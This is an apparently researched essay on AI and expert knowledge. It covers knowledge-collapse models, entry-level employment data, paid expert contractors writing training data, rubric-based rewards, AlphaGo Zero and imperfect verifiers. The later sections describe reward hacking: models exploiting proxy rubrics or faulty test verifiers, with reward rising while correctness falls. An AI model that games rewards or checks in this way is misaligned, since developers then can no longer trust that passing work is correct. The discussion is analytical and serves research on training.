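In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object to a cap on accuracy because no company has an incentive to make its product worse, and governments would struggle to define accuracy well enough to limit it. They think rules for single professions are more feasible, and they prefer better pooling of knowledge to a cap. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer also prefers better pooling and argues that the model leaves out how strongly financial markets already reward private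 predictions over checking and sharing knowledge.

### People who keep learning anyway

Everyone in the model is alike, and nobody grows old or teaches. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that the model therefore leaves out the people most likely to prevent a collapse. Robbins cites the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that in every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. Much of their work benefits younger relatives. Senior practitioners who teach or maintain standards play a similar role in a profession. AI advice doesn't remove their reason to work, because they weren't working to solve a problem of their own.

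Even a small group like this changes the result, because its members keep studying however low k falls. Suppose that in the example with 50% accuracy, they recover 1% of the missing knowledge in each round, whatever everyone else does. General knowledge then settles at about 14% instead of zero. If they recover 5%, it settles at about 62%. Robbins is right that the field no longer collapses completely, but it may still keep little of its former knowledge if the group is small. The older generation's future members are also today's novices, who now have less reason to learn.

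Kallel and El Louadi point out that the result depends on how much people's effort to learn falls as AI answers improve, an elasticity that nobody has measured. Doctors and lawyers have to qualify, and they can lose their licence or reputation if they do poor work, so they may keep learning even when an AI answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that required training can sustain a minimum of knowledge in medicine. Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating the elasticity by tracking people's public contributions as different teams get AI assistants at different times. They warn that this would capture short-run behaviour, and that a move to private channels could look like a loss of effort. They also note that people made similar predictions about writing, printing and calculators, though they accept that AI differs because it can replace the reasoning itself.

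### If the AI adds to general knowledge, or depends on it

In the basic model, AI advises people about their own situations but discovers nothing of general use. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two variations. If better AI also improves pooling, general knowledge still shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough. If AI produces general knowledge directly, as it can in mathematics and games where a program can check the result, general knowledge never falls to zero.

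In the simplified example, knowledge from an AI has the same effect as knowledge from Robbins's older generation, so an AI that recovers 5% of what is missing in each round also keeps k at about 62%. Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest point is its assumption that AI adds nothing. They cite AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to all biologists. They add that AI could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so less effort might still produce more shared knowledge.

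The economic model also keeps the AI's accuracy fixed while human knowledge disappears. That is plausible for an AI that learned from a good archive and works in a slowly changing field. But in a changing field, an AI that imitates experts would probably get worse as people knew less. Its decline could prevent a collapse, because less accurate advice gives people more reason to study. If the AI's accuracy in the example is always half of k instead of a constant 50%, general knowledge settles at about 70%.

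This correction works only if people notice that the advice has got worse. A lawyer who has never reviewed a contract unaided may not notice, and would then keep relying on the model as before. Kallel and El Louadi say that worsening advice in fields that rely heavily on AI would be the most distinctive sign of the feared loop, and that it would count against the theory if advice in those fields did not worsen over a long enough period.

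### Who learns from whom

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models tacit knowledge, the practical judgment that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by working alongside someone who has it rather than from textbooks or public answers. Ide cites a study at a large company in which younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

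Each person in Ide's model is first a novice and then an expert. An expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, and each novice acquires exactly that expert's skill. The best experts train several successors each, while the weakest train none, so average skill rises from one generation to the next. If n is the number of novices per expert, output eventually grows by a factor of n^θ per generation, where θ is larger when exceptional experts are more common.

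Automating routine tasks raises output at once because machines do them better. But each of the best experts now takes fewer novices, so the other novices have to learn from weaker experts. In the example that Ide plots, n falls from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5. By the model's formulas, output immediately rises by 68%, but then grows by about 10% per generation instead of 30%. After three generations, it is slightly below what it would have been without automation. No novice loses a job in this example, so employment figures alone would not show the problem.

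Novices would gain from paying to train with a top expert, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because a bank could not verify or repossess their skills. The most they can offer is unpaid work. Once a machine can do that work, novices have less to offer in exchange for training, and experts have no reason to consider the future value of the training they stop providing.

The outcome reverses if automation saves the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and more novices in total. Technology that creates new tasks for novices also speeds up growth, and automating chores that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, and suggests subsidies for junior jobs with good mentors or limits on some entry-level automation. Ide also mentions that AI might pass on tacit knowledge by showing novices many examples and answering their questions.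 A model that imitates experts might do some of this, since it learns from what experts did, including things they could not have explained.

### Fewer young people in AI-exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looks for such displacement in records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It reports that, among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, and that employment of experienced workers remained stable.

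In a revised version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) put the gap at 19%. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that were in the data throughout. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore at 0.89/1.10, or 81%, of the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the rest.

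The first version of the study, with data to July 2025, reported 13%, but the three published figures are not a consistent series because only the 13% and 16% include the adjustment for firms. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by about 4 percentage points in 11 months.

Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Total employment has still grown, by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% across the whole sample.

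Critics have proposed other causes, especially the rise in interest rates that began in 2022. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that interest rates affect employment as a whole but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell more than other hiring. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

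The researchers themselves raise several objections that are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when they account for the level of education in each occupation. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that improvements to the data have made the estimates that adjust for firms more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers describe the gap as a pattern and do not claim that AI caused it.

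Some other studies found similar results. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, Garicano (2025) adds that these firms mainly slowed their hiring of juniors and promoted more of their existing ones. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. However, fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

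Using US survey data, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that broader rate did not rise significantly either.

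This doesn't necessarily conflict with the payroll figures. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer but now works in a less exposed job is employed, but isn't learning to program at work. The supply of future experts depends on how many people enter a field and whom they learn from. The payroll data help estimate the number of entrants, but Ide notes that researchers don't yet know where the displaced juniors went. There are anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

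Even a lasting fall in hiring would reduce the number of experts only slowly. If every new intake were 19% smaller and careers lasted 40 years, a field would have about 5% fewer people after ten years, and the shortage among those with 20 years' experience would begin only after 20 years. Employers would have time to raise hiring again, but they could also keep their intake low for many years before they lacked senior people to check a model's work.

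## Paying experts to produce training data

AI developers already pay some senior professionals to spend part of their week checking models. The best-known firm in this market is Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023. It recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and writers as contractors and sells the data they produce to AI developers. Mercor's contractors sign confidentiality agreements, whereas programmers on Stack Overflow produced similar data publicly and for free.

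Mercor began as a recruitment site that used AI interviews to match software engineers abroad with technology companies. According to *Feeding the machine*, the data company Scale AI then asked Mercor for a thousand coders. When some of them complained about missed pay, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to work directly with AI developers instead of through Scale.

### The size of the market

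In November 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a $750 million funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. Foody puts the company's network at more than five million experts, but far fewer work at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors, about 0.6% of the network, a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

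Advertised rates are much higher than that average suggests. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. A contractor paid $400 an hour would earn $133 in 20 minutes, so most contractors must earn much less per hour or work only a little each day.

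Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. Growth was fastest at the end of the period. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, quotes Foody as putting annualized revenue for June (the month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at over $2 billion.

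These are gross figures. Contractors receive about two thirds of the money, according to a Chinese summary of the same documents by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor also lost a large customer, Meta, because of a data breach this spring.

Mercor has several large rivals. Handshake, which started as a job site for college graduates, now has AI training revenue running at nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Surge AI was worth $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

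### Demonstrations, comparisons and rubrics

*You Could Be Next*, an article by The Verge and New York Magazine, gives the most detailed account of the work, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. 凤凰网 published it in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The workers mostly produce three kinds of data.

A demonstration is an ideal answer that the expert writes for the model to imitate. Some contractors also write out each step of their thinking in the style of a chatbot's reasoning. In larger projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out their jobs. They get email accounts and calendars, and produce a hundred or more files about, for example, an invented mining company that is considering building data centres.

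Developers also buy records of real work. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a person using an application and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work.

In a comparison, the expert sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. IT之家's *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers compare code from two models for Anthropic. They work through another data company, Snorkel AI, and receive $280 for each task, which takes about an hour.

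A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid. Developers want rubrics because much professional work has no automatic test. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis is sound. An expert writes the rubric, and another model can then use it to grade answers.

### From a lawyer's list to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, explain how to turn such a list into a number for training. Each criterion has a weight. A language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets each one, and the reward is

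reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for the following question. It is March 2027, and a business customer in the EU wants to know whether its cloud provider may charge for moving its data to a competitor. Using Gunjal and colleagues' weights, the rubric might be:

1. The answer states that the provider may not charge for the switch. (Essential, 1.0)
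2. It explains that the provider may still charge, at cost, for moving data between two clouds used in parallel. (Important, 0.7)
3. It suggests new wording for the clause. (Important, 0.7)
4. It fits on one page. (Optional, 0.3)
5. It avoids citing laws or cases that do not exist. (Pitfall, 0.9)

The weights add up to 3.6. The model in training now answers the question four times:

| Attempt | Criteria met | Weight met | Reward |
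|---|---|---|---|
| A: right about the fee, with new wording, but too long and silent on parallel use | 1, 3, 5 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| B: short and polished, but applies the old limit on fees | 3, 4, 5 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| C: complete and correct, but too long | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3.3 | 0.92 |
| D: short and right about the fee, but cites an invented case | 1, 4 | 1.3 | 0.36 |

The average reward is 0.63. Gunjal and colleagues use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. It makes answers like A and C more likely and answers like B and D less likely. The process then repeats with this and thousands of other questions.

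The rewards in this example also depend heavily on the weights. Attempt B gets more than half marks although its legal advice is wrong, and a blank page would score 0.33 because it is short and cites nothing false. If the lawyer raised the weight of the first criterion from 1 to 3, B's reward would fall to 0.34 and the blank page's to 0.21.

Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights for the criteria can be brittle. They got better results overall by giving the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, but nobody can then see how the judge balanced them.

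A program can check some criteria more reliably than a language model can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria with a definite answer, such as a specific time, from those that require understanding the text. In the example, a program could measure the length, but a model would have to judge the explanation of parallel use. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting reward a proxy, because the judge's marks only stand in for the quality the developer wants.

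### Fewer expert hours for each attempt

The lawyer writes this list once, and the judge can apply it to any number of answers. Gunjal and colleagues had their model answer each question 16 times per round. If the lawyer's question were used in ten rounds, the judge would mark 160 answers.

If the rubric took the lawyer three hours at $400 an hour, it would cost $1,200, or $7.50 per attempt, plus the cost of running the models. Marking each attempt by hand, at ten minutes apiece, would take the lawyer almost 27 hours and cost about $10,700. If the lawyer spent the three hours writing a demonstration instead, the model would have one answer to copy.

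A rubric is also easier to update than an archive. When the law on switching fees changes, a lawyer can correct the first criterion in a minute, and every later attempt gets the right reward. The invented law firm would have to replace the old fee limit in every saved contract. But if nobody corrects the rubric, all 160 attempts push the model towards outdated advice.

Models can do much of the writing as well. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 medical questions from HealthBench, a test for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others:

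| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark for agreement with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer did worse, which supports Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that expert guidance matters. But the table also shows that physicians' own rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer, so an expert who only writes the answer may contribute most of what the training needs. The small gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main tests, so some of the gains may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini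 scores highly.

A separate rubric for each question worked better than a single list of general rules such as "the response is concise". So someone or something has to identify what each question requires. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several leading models propose the criteria and another step merges them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that collects criteria from the web. These methods should work well where the answer is already written down, but they are less promising for tacit knowledge, such as which risks a particular client will accept.

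### Will developers keep buying?

The leading developers still pay for human judgement, even in programming, where automatic checks are strong. The engineers on the Anthropic project were judging whether the code was simple and easy to maintain, which running it would not reveal. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* similarly reports that training with automatic checks on some questions and rubrics on others did better than training with either alone.

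Revenue doesn't measure how much the data improves the models, though. Developers in close competition may pay a lot for a small improvement, and revenue can rise because of higher prices as well as more hours of work. According to 硅星人Pro, Chinese model developers now calculate the return on the data they buy and train models with and without it to measure the difference. They have blacklisted suppliers whose data was very poor. Mercor nevertheless wants Chinese developers as clients and plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

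Demand also shifts as models improve. Developers often want rubrics only for tasks that their current model fails, so contractors have to write "stumpers", questions the model gets wrong. One worker, whom the article calls Katya, joined a project almost identical to one she had enjoyed, but now she also had to stump the model, in the same number of hours and for $8 an hour less.

Mercor argues that most of the work remains to be done. Its paper *A benchmark map of the US economy* looked for tests of AI on the tasks that make up 923 American occupations, and found reasonable coverage of at least one task in only 208. The tests covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but 12 of 89 in health care. Mercor estimates that 90% of working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

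Mercor sells such tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps. It counted only 29 collections of tests and left out those that models have already mastered. It warns that an incomplete list makes coverage look too low. But the uneven pattern is plausible. The tests cover many of a lawyer's tasks and hardly any of a court clerk's. If developers move on to clerks' tasks, demand for experts could continue for years while lawyers get less of the work.

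The company is preparing to rely less on AI developers. It reportedly forecasts that they will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from start-ups and large companies. Foody argues that every business will need to test and train models on its own way of doing things, which no general model can know. This demand seems more durable because companies keep changing their procedures, whereas a skill that stays the same, such as describing what happens in a video, has to be taught only once.

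Contractors may get a smaller share of this business's revenue. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay counts as a direct cost, they would receive at most 44% of revenue in 2030, compared with about two thirds now. One possible reason is a shift to simulated software in which models practise tasks and a program checks the result. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds such simulations, in July 2026.

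### Contractors who use AI themselves

People paid to produce expert data may use a language model to do it, even though the developer expects the data to be free of model influence. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to summarize medical research. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognizes machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model.

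*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up by the same researchers and several colleagues, put LLM use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

Both studies looked at ordinary online workers doing a task that chatbots do well, so the figures may not apply to a lawyer paid $400 an hour. No comparable public estimate appears to exist for such professionals. They have more to lose if a client catches them, but today's models do professional work far better than those of 2023 did, which makes cheating more tempting and harder to detect.

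The interviews suggest that time pressure is part of the problem. One retail specialist's time limit for writing each stumper fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI, and had it rewrite anything that did.

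The data companies forbid experts from using AI to produce training data. They told reporters that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. Their staff described keeping machine-written text out of the data as a constant battle. 硅星人Pro also mentions reports of more deliberate cheating, in which experts put their names to synthetic data.

Monitoring can produce false records. A television writer, whom the article calls Chris, saw colleagues disappear from projects after they exceeded the time limit. He began turning off the timer while reading the instructions, and worked unpaid whenever a task took too long. The client would see a task finished on time, and might base the next limit on the recorded time.

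The harm from experts' use of AI depends on what they are writing. If a chatbot helps to write a stumper, the developer can still check whether its model fails the question. If a chatbot writes a demonstration, the developer has paid an expert's price for synthetic data. AI use can do the most damage in a rubric, because one wrong criterion affects every attempt that the judge marks. If a lawyer asked a chatbot for the rule on switching fees and copied an outdated answer into the first criterion, the rubric would reward attempt B and penalize the three that were right about the fee.

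A second expert could catch that mistake, and Mercor and Snorkel have other people review contractors' work. But how well reviewers catch mistakes depends on their knowledge and the time they are given. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test whose problems human engineers had approved. According to 硅星人Pro, 59.4% of the 138 problems checked had serious faults.

### Contractors who have lost their old jobs

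Many of the people who teach models have fewer chances to practise what they teach. Katya took the work after AI had automated much of content marketing. Chris wrote episodes of a television show until its makers let him go, and he later learned that they were drafting new ones with ChatGPT. Ernest was an online tutor until a chatbot replaced him, and he now marks the start and end of speech in recordings. Futurism quotes a video editor at Mercor who said, "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday." It also describes a car journalist who lost his job in 2024 and now critiques text for the company.

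Not everyone is in this position. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists people with full-time jobs who train models in their spare time, as well as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. None of these accounts gives the share of each group, and nobody seems to have tested whether contractors who have left their profession produce worse data.

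How long experts' knowledge stays useful after they leave practice probably depends on the field. A scriptwriter's sense of a good scene should last for years, but a lawyer who left practice in 2025 may not know how courts and clients have responded to a rule from 2027. Contractors who produce training data write careful answers and look for mistakes, which may help them maintain some skills, but they rarely find out whether their advice would have worked. For example, the team that invents a mining company records what its members think they would do, but no real company bears the losses if they are wrong.

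Falling pay could make the problem worse by driving away people who have other work. *Short Changed* (Wilkins) reports that Mercor cancelled thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. One worker explained why people stayed: "We needed to have the guaranteed income, even if it's demoralizing." AI Productivity reports that about 5,000 people were on the cancelled project and quotes Mercor's reply that the new one offered "steadier task volumes" and allowed more hours a week. Those terms may well appeal to someone with no other job, but a practising doctor has little reason to accept less money.

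Foody presents the work as a new occupation and expects AI to create more opportunities for people to apply their expertise. Mercor still recruits widely. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces an email inviting Horgan, a science writer, to join a network of "generalists" who write questions and reference answers and grade models' reasoning.

It is less clear where the next generation of contractors would get their expertise. The job site Handshake found in August 2025 that its job postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%. Handshake now also directs job seekers to AI training work. That work may give graduates an income, but a developer buying a rubric on contract law would still want to know whether and how recently its author had negotiated a contract.

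## Go and other fields where answers can be checked

In the board game Go, a program can apply the rules and work out who won. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this check to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned from no human games and beat every earlier version of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero is the strongest evidence that a model can do without experts, but its training relied on a check that is always right. In most other work the check is sometimes wrong, or only people can make it. For example, a developer training a model to give contract advice needs a lawyer to write the rubric, because no program can reliably tell good advice from bad.

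### From human games to self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A computer can't examine every possible game, so it needs a way to tell which moves are worth considering.

The original AlphaGo first learned from people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how a neural network was trained on 30 million positions from an internet Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. After this training, it won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the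 winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

Human games stayed useful even after AlphaGo had trained by self-play. AlphaGo used the network trained to imitate human players to suggest moves when it looked ahead, because that network worked better for this than the stronger one trained by self-play. The researchers presume this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best move.

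In 2017, DeepMind left out the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned:

1. A neural network starts with random settings. For any position, it gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and favours the moves that the simulations explored most.
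3. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules and labels every position with the eventual winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the results of the search, and its estimates towards the actual winners.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and produces the next games.

After training for three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This score is little evidence of the value of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues estimate that the design improved AlphaGo by about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By the usual Elo formula, a player with a lead of that size would win about 999 games in 1,000.

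A match against AlphaGo Master is more informative. Master used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some human-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11, though Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human moves. It was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours while remaining worse at predicting human moves. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up early. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applies a more general form of the method to those two games.

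### What the rules and the search contributed

AlphaGo Zero's training went against most of the advice on avoiding model collapse. All its data was synthetic, and it learned only from the latest 500,000 games, so new games kept replacing old ones. Language models trained in a similar way got worse.

The difference is that the rules of Go determined the result of every game, regardless of what the network predicted. If the network overrated a move, the program lost more often after playing it than the network had predicted, and the next round of training corrected the estimate.

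The search also gave the network better moves to copy than the network could choose alone. Without looking ahead, the fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the whole program. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games, so the network alone would almost never have beaten the program. Training the network to copy the search's moves resembles DAgger, with the search in the expert's place.

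The developers also kept the program's play varied. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose among moves in proportion to how often its search had explored them, instead of always playing the most explored move. It also added random noise so that it might try any legal move. An unusual opening could therefore return even if the program had stopped playing it.

People still supplied the rules, the layout of the board and the fact that a rotated position is equivalent to the original. They also had to choose a scoring method. Under the usual human rules, the score isn't well defined if the game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so the developers used scoring rules that a program can always apply. Because a program can simulate Go exactly, AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, whereas a hospital can't try millions of bad treatments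 to find the ones that work.

### Human players after AlphaGo

Human Go players improved once AI no longer needed them, though they might have been expected to lose interest or skill. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to compare each move with the best alternative. The quality of play changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose substantially.

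Players did more than memorize the program's moves. The 60% or so of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

Professionals also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. On the researchers' quality index, the move that first departed from all known games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, but only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

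The study compares periods and has no group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes may have contributed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Players accepted more complicated positions after AlphaGo, but this trend had begun after 2008, when weaker Go programs were already improving.

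There are also signs that players have become more alike. Cerioli and colleagues cite research that found players converging on fewer patterns. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that on an online chess platform, the variety of openings across all players falls as they gain experience with AI analysis. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings, since players can abandon old openings and all adopt the same new ones.

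Go professionals study with programs but have to play tournament games without them, while AccComp's accountants let the software do the work and never had to do it themselves. Go professionals also have a reason to stay good at something machines do better, because audiences still want to watch people play, but few employers would pay for human skill when machines do the work better.

### Tests for programs and proofs

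Programming is one of the fields most like Go. A developer can give a model a task, run the program it writes against a set of tests, and reward the model if the program passes. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The tests are the verifier, which accepts or rejects the model's output.

Tests sometimes give wrong results, but training can tolerate some errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the rewards of an 8-billion-parameter model learning to write short Python programs. Its average score stayed within one percentage point of a model trained with correct rewards at error rates of up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The experiment had few runs, so the real losses could be larger.

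*Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a checker's quality as

J = share of correct programs it accepts − share of wrong programs it accepts.

If the tests accept 95% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.65. The average reward is then 0.65 higher for a correct program than for a wrong one, so training still favours correct programs, though the signal is weaker than with perfect tests.

That reasoning assumes the errors are spread at random. Suppose the tests for a program that counts working days never include a public holiday. An otherwise correct program that ignores holidays will pass, and if such programs are easier to write, the model will learn to write them. It will then make this mistake every time, even if the average error rate is tiny.

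*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model's reward from a faulty verifier rose while its answers became less correct. A correction based on audits reversed the trend. An audit needs a more reliable check than the verifier, and in some fields that check has to come from a person who knows the work.

Mathematics has stricter checkers. In a proof language such as Lean, a small program confirms that every step follows from the ones before. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass, without anyone having to read the failures.

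But the checker confirms only the statement as written. Lean treats a number divided by zero as zero, for convenience, so a carelessly written theorem about fractions may be easy to prove for a reason its author never intended. A mathematician still has to decide whether the formal statement means what it should, but this is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

### A verifier centred on the wrong value

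A verifier can also have a consistent preference. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this with a linear regression that predicts a number y from inputs x. The model learns its weights from real data, generates synthetic examples, and trains the next model only on those that a verifier accepts. The verifier has its own weights, θc, and accepts an example if

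|y − x·θc| ≤ r × ‖x‖ + σc.

The left side is the distance between the synthetic answer and the answer the verifier would have given. The right side is the tolerance, where ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs, r is smaller for a stricter verifier, and σc allows for random variation. The model has no access to the verifier's weights, only to whether each example passed.

For a simpler version with one number, suppose two firms want to know how long cloud providers take to hand over a customer's data. The true average is 10 days, with a standard deviation of 2. Each firm has timed only four cases, and by chance firm A's average is 11.5 days and firm B's is 8.5.

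Each firm's model generates a very large number of durations around its own estimate, with the same standard deviation. An experienced manager, who thinks 9 days is normal, accepts anything between 6 and 12 days and rejects the rest. The average of the accepted durations becomes the new estimate, and the process repeats:

| Round | Firm A's estimate | Firm B's estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
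| 0 (real data) | 11.50 | 8.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 10.23 | 8.73 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 9.66 | 8.85 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 9.36 | 8.92 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 9.11 | 8.97 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 9.01 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

The first round halves the gap between the firms, from 3 days to 1.5, because the manager's range excludes many of the values that bad luck had made too common. It also lowers the average of the two estimates from exactly 10 to about 9.5. Yi and colleagues call this trading variance for bias, meaning that the estimates depend less on chance but shift towards the manager's view. At first, the trade cuts the error by more than half.

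But the variance can only shrink to zero, while the bias keeps growing until both firms' estimates reach 9. The error is lowest after two rounds and then rises. It ends up below its starting level only because the firms had so little data. A firm that had timed 100 cases would typically have started within about 0.2 days of the truth and ended up a day away.

Yi and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in their regression. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model's weights converge to the verifier's, which are the true weights if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the weights the model converges to.

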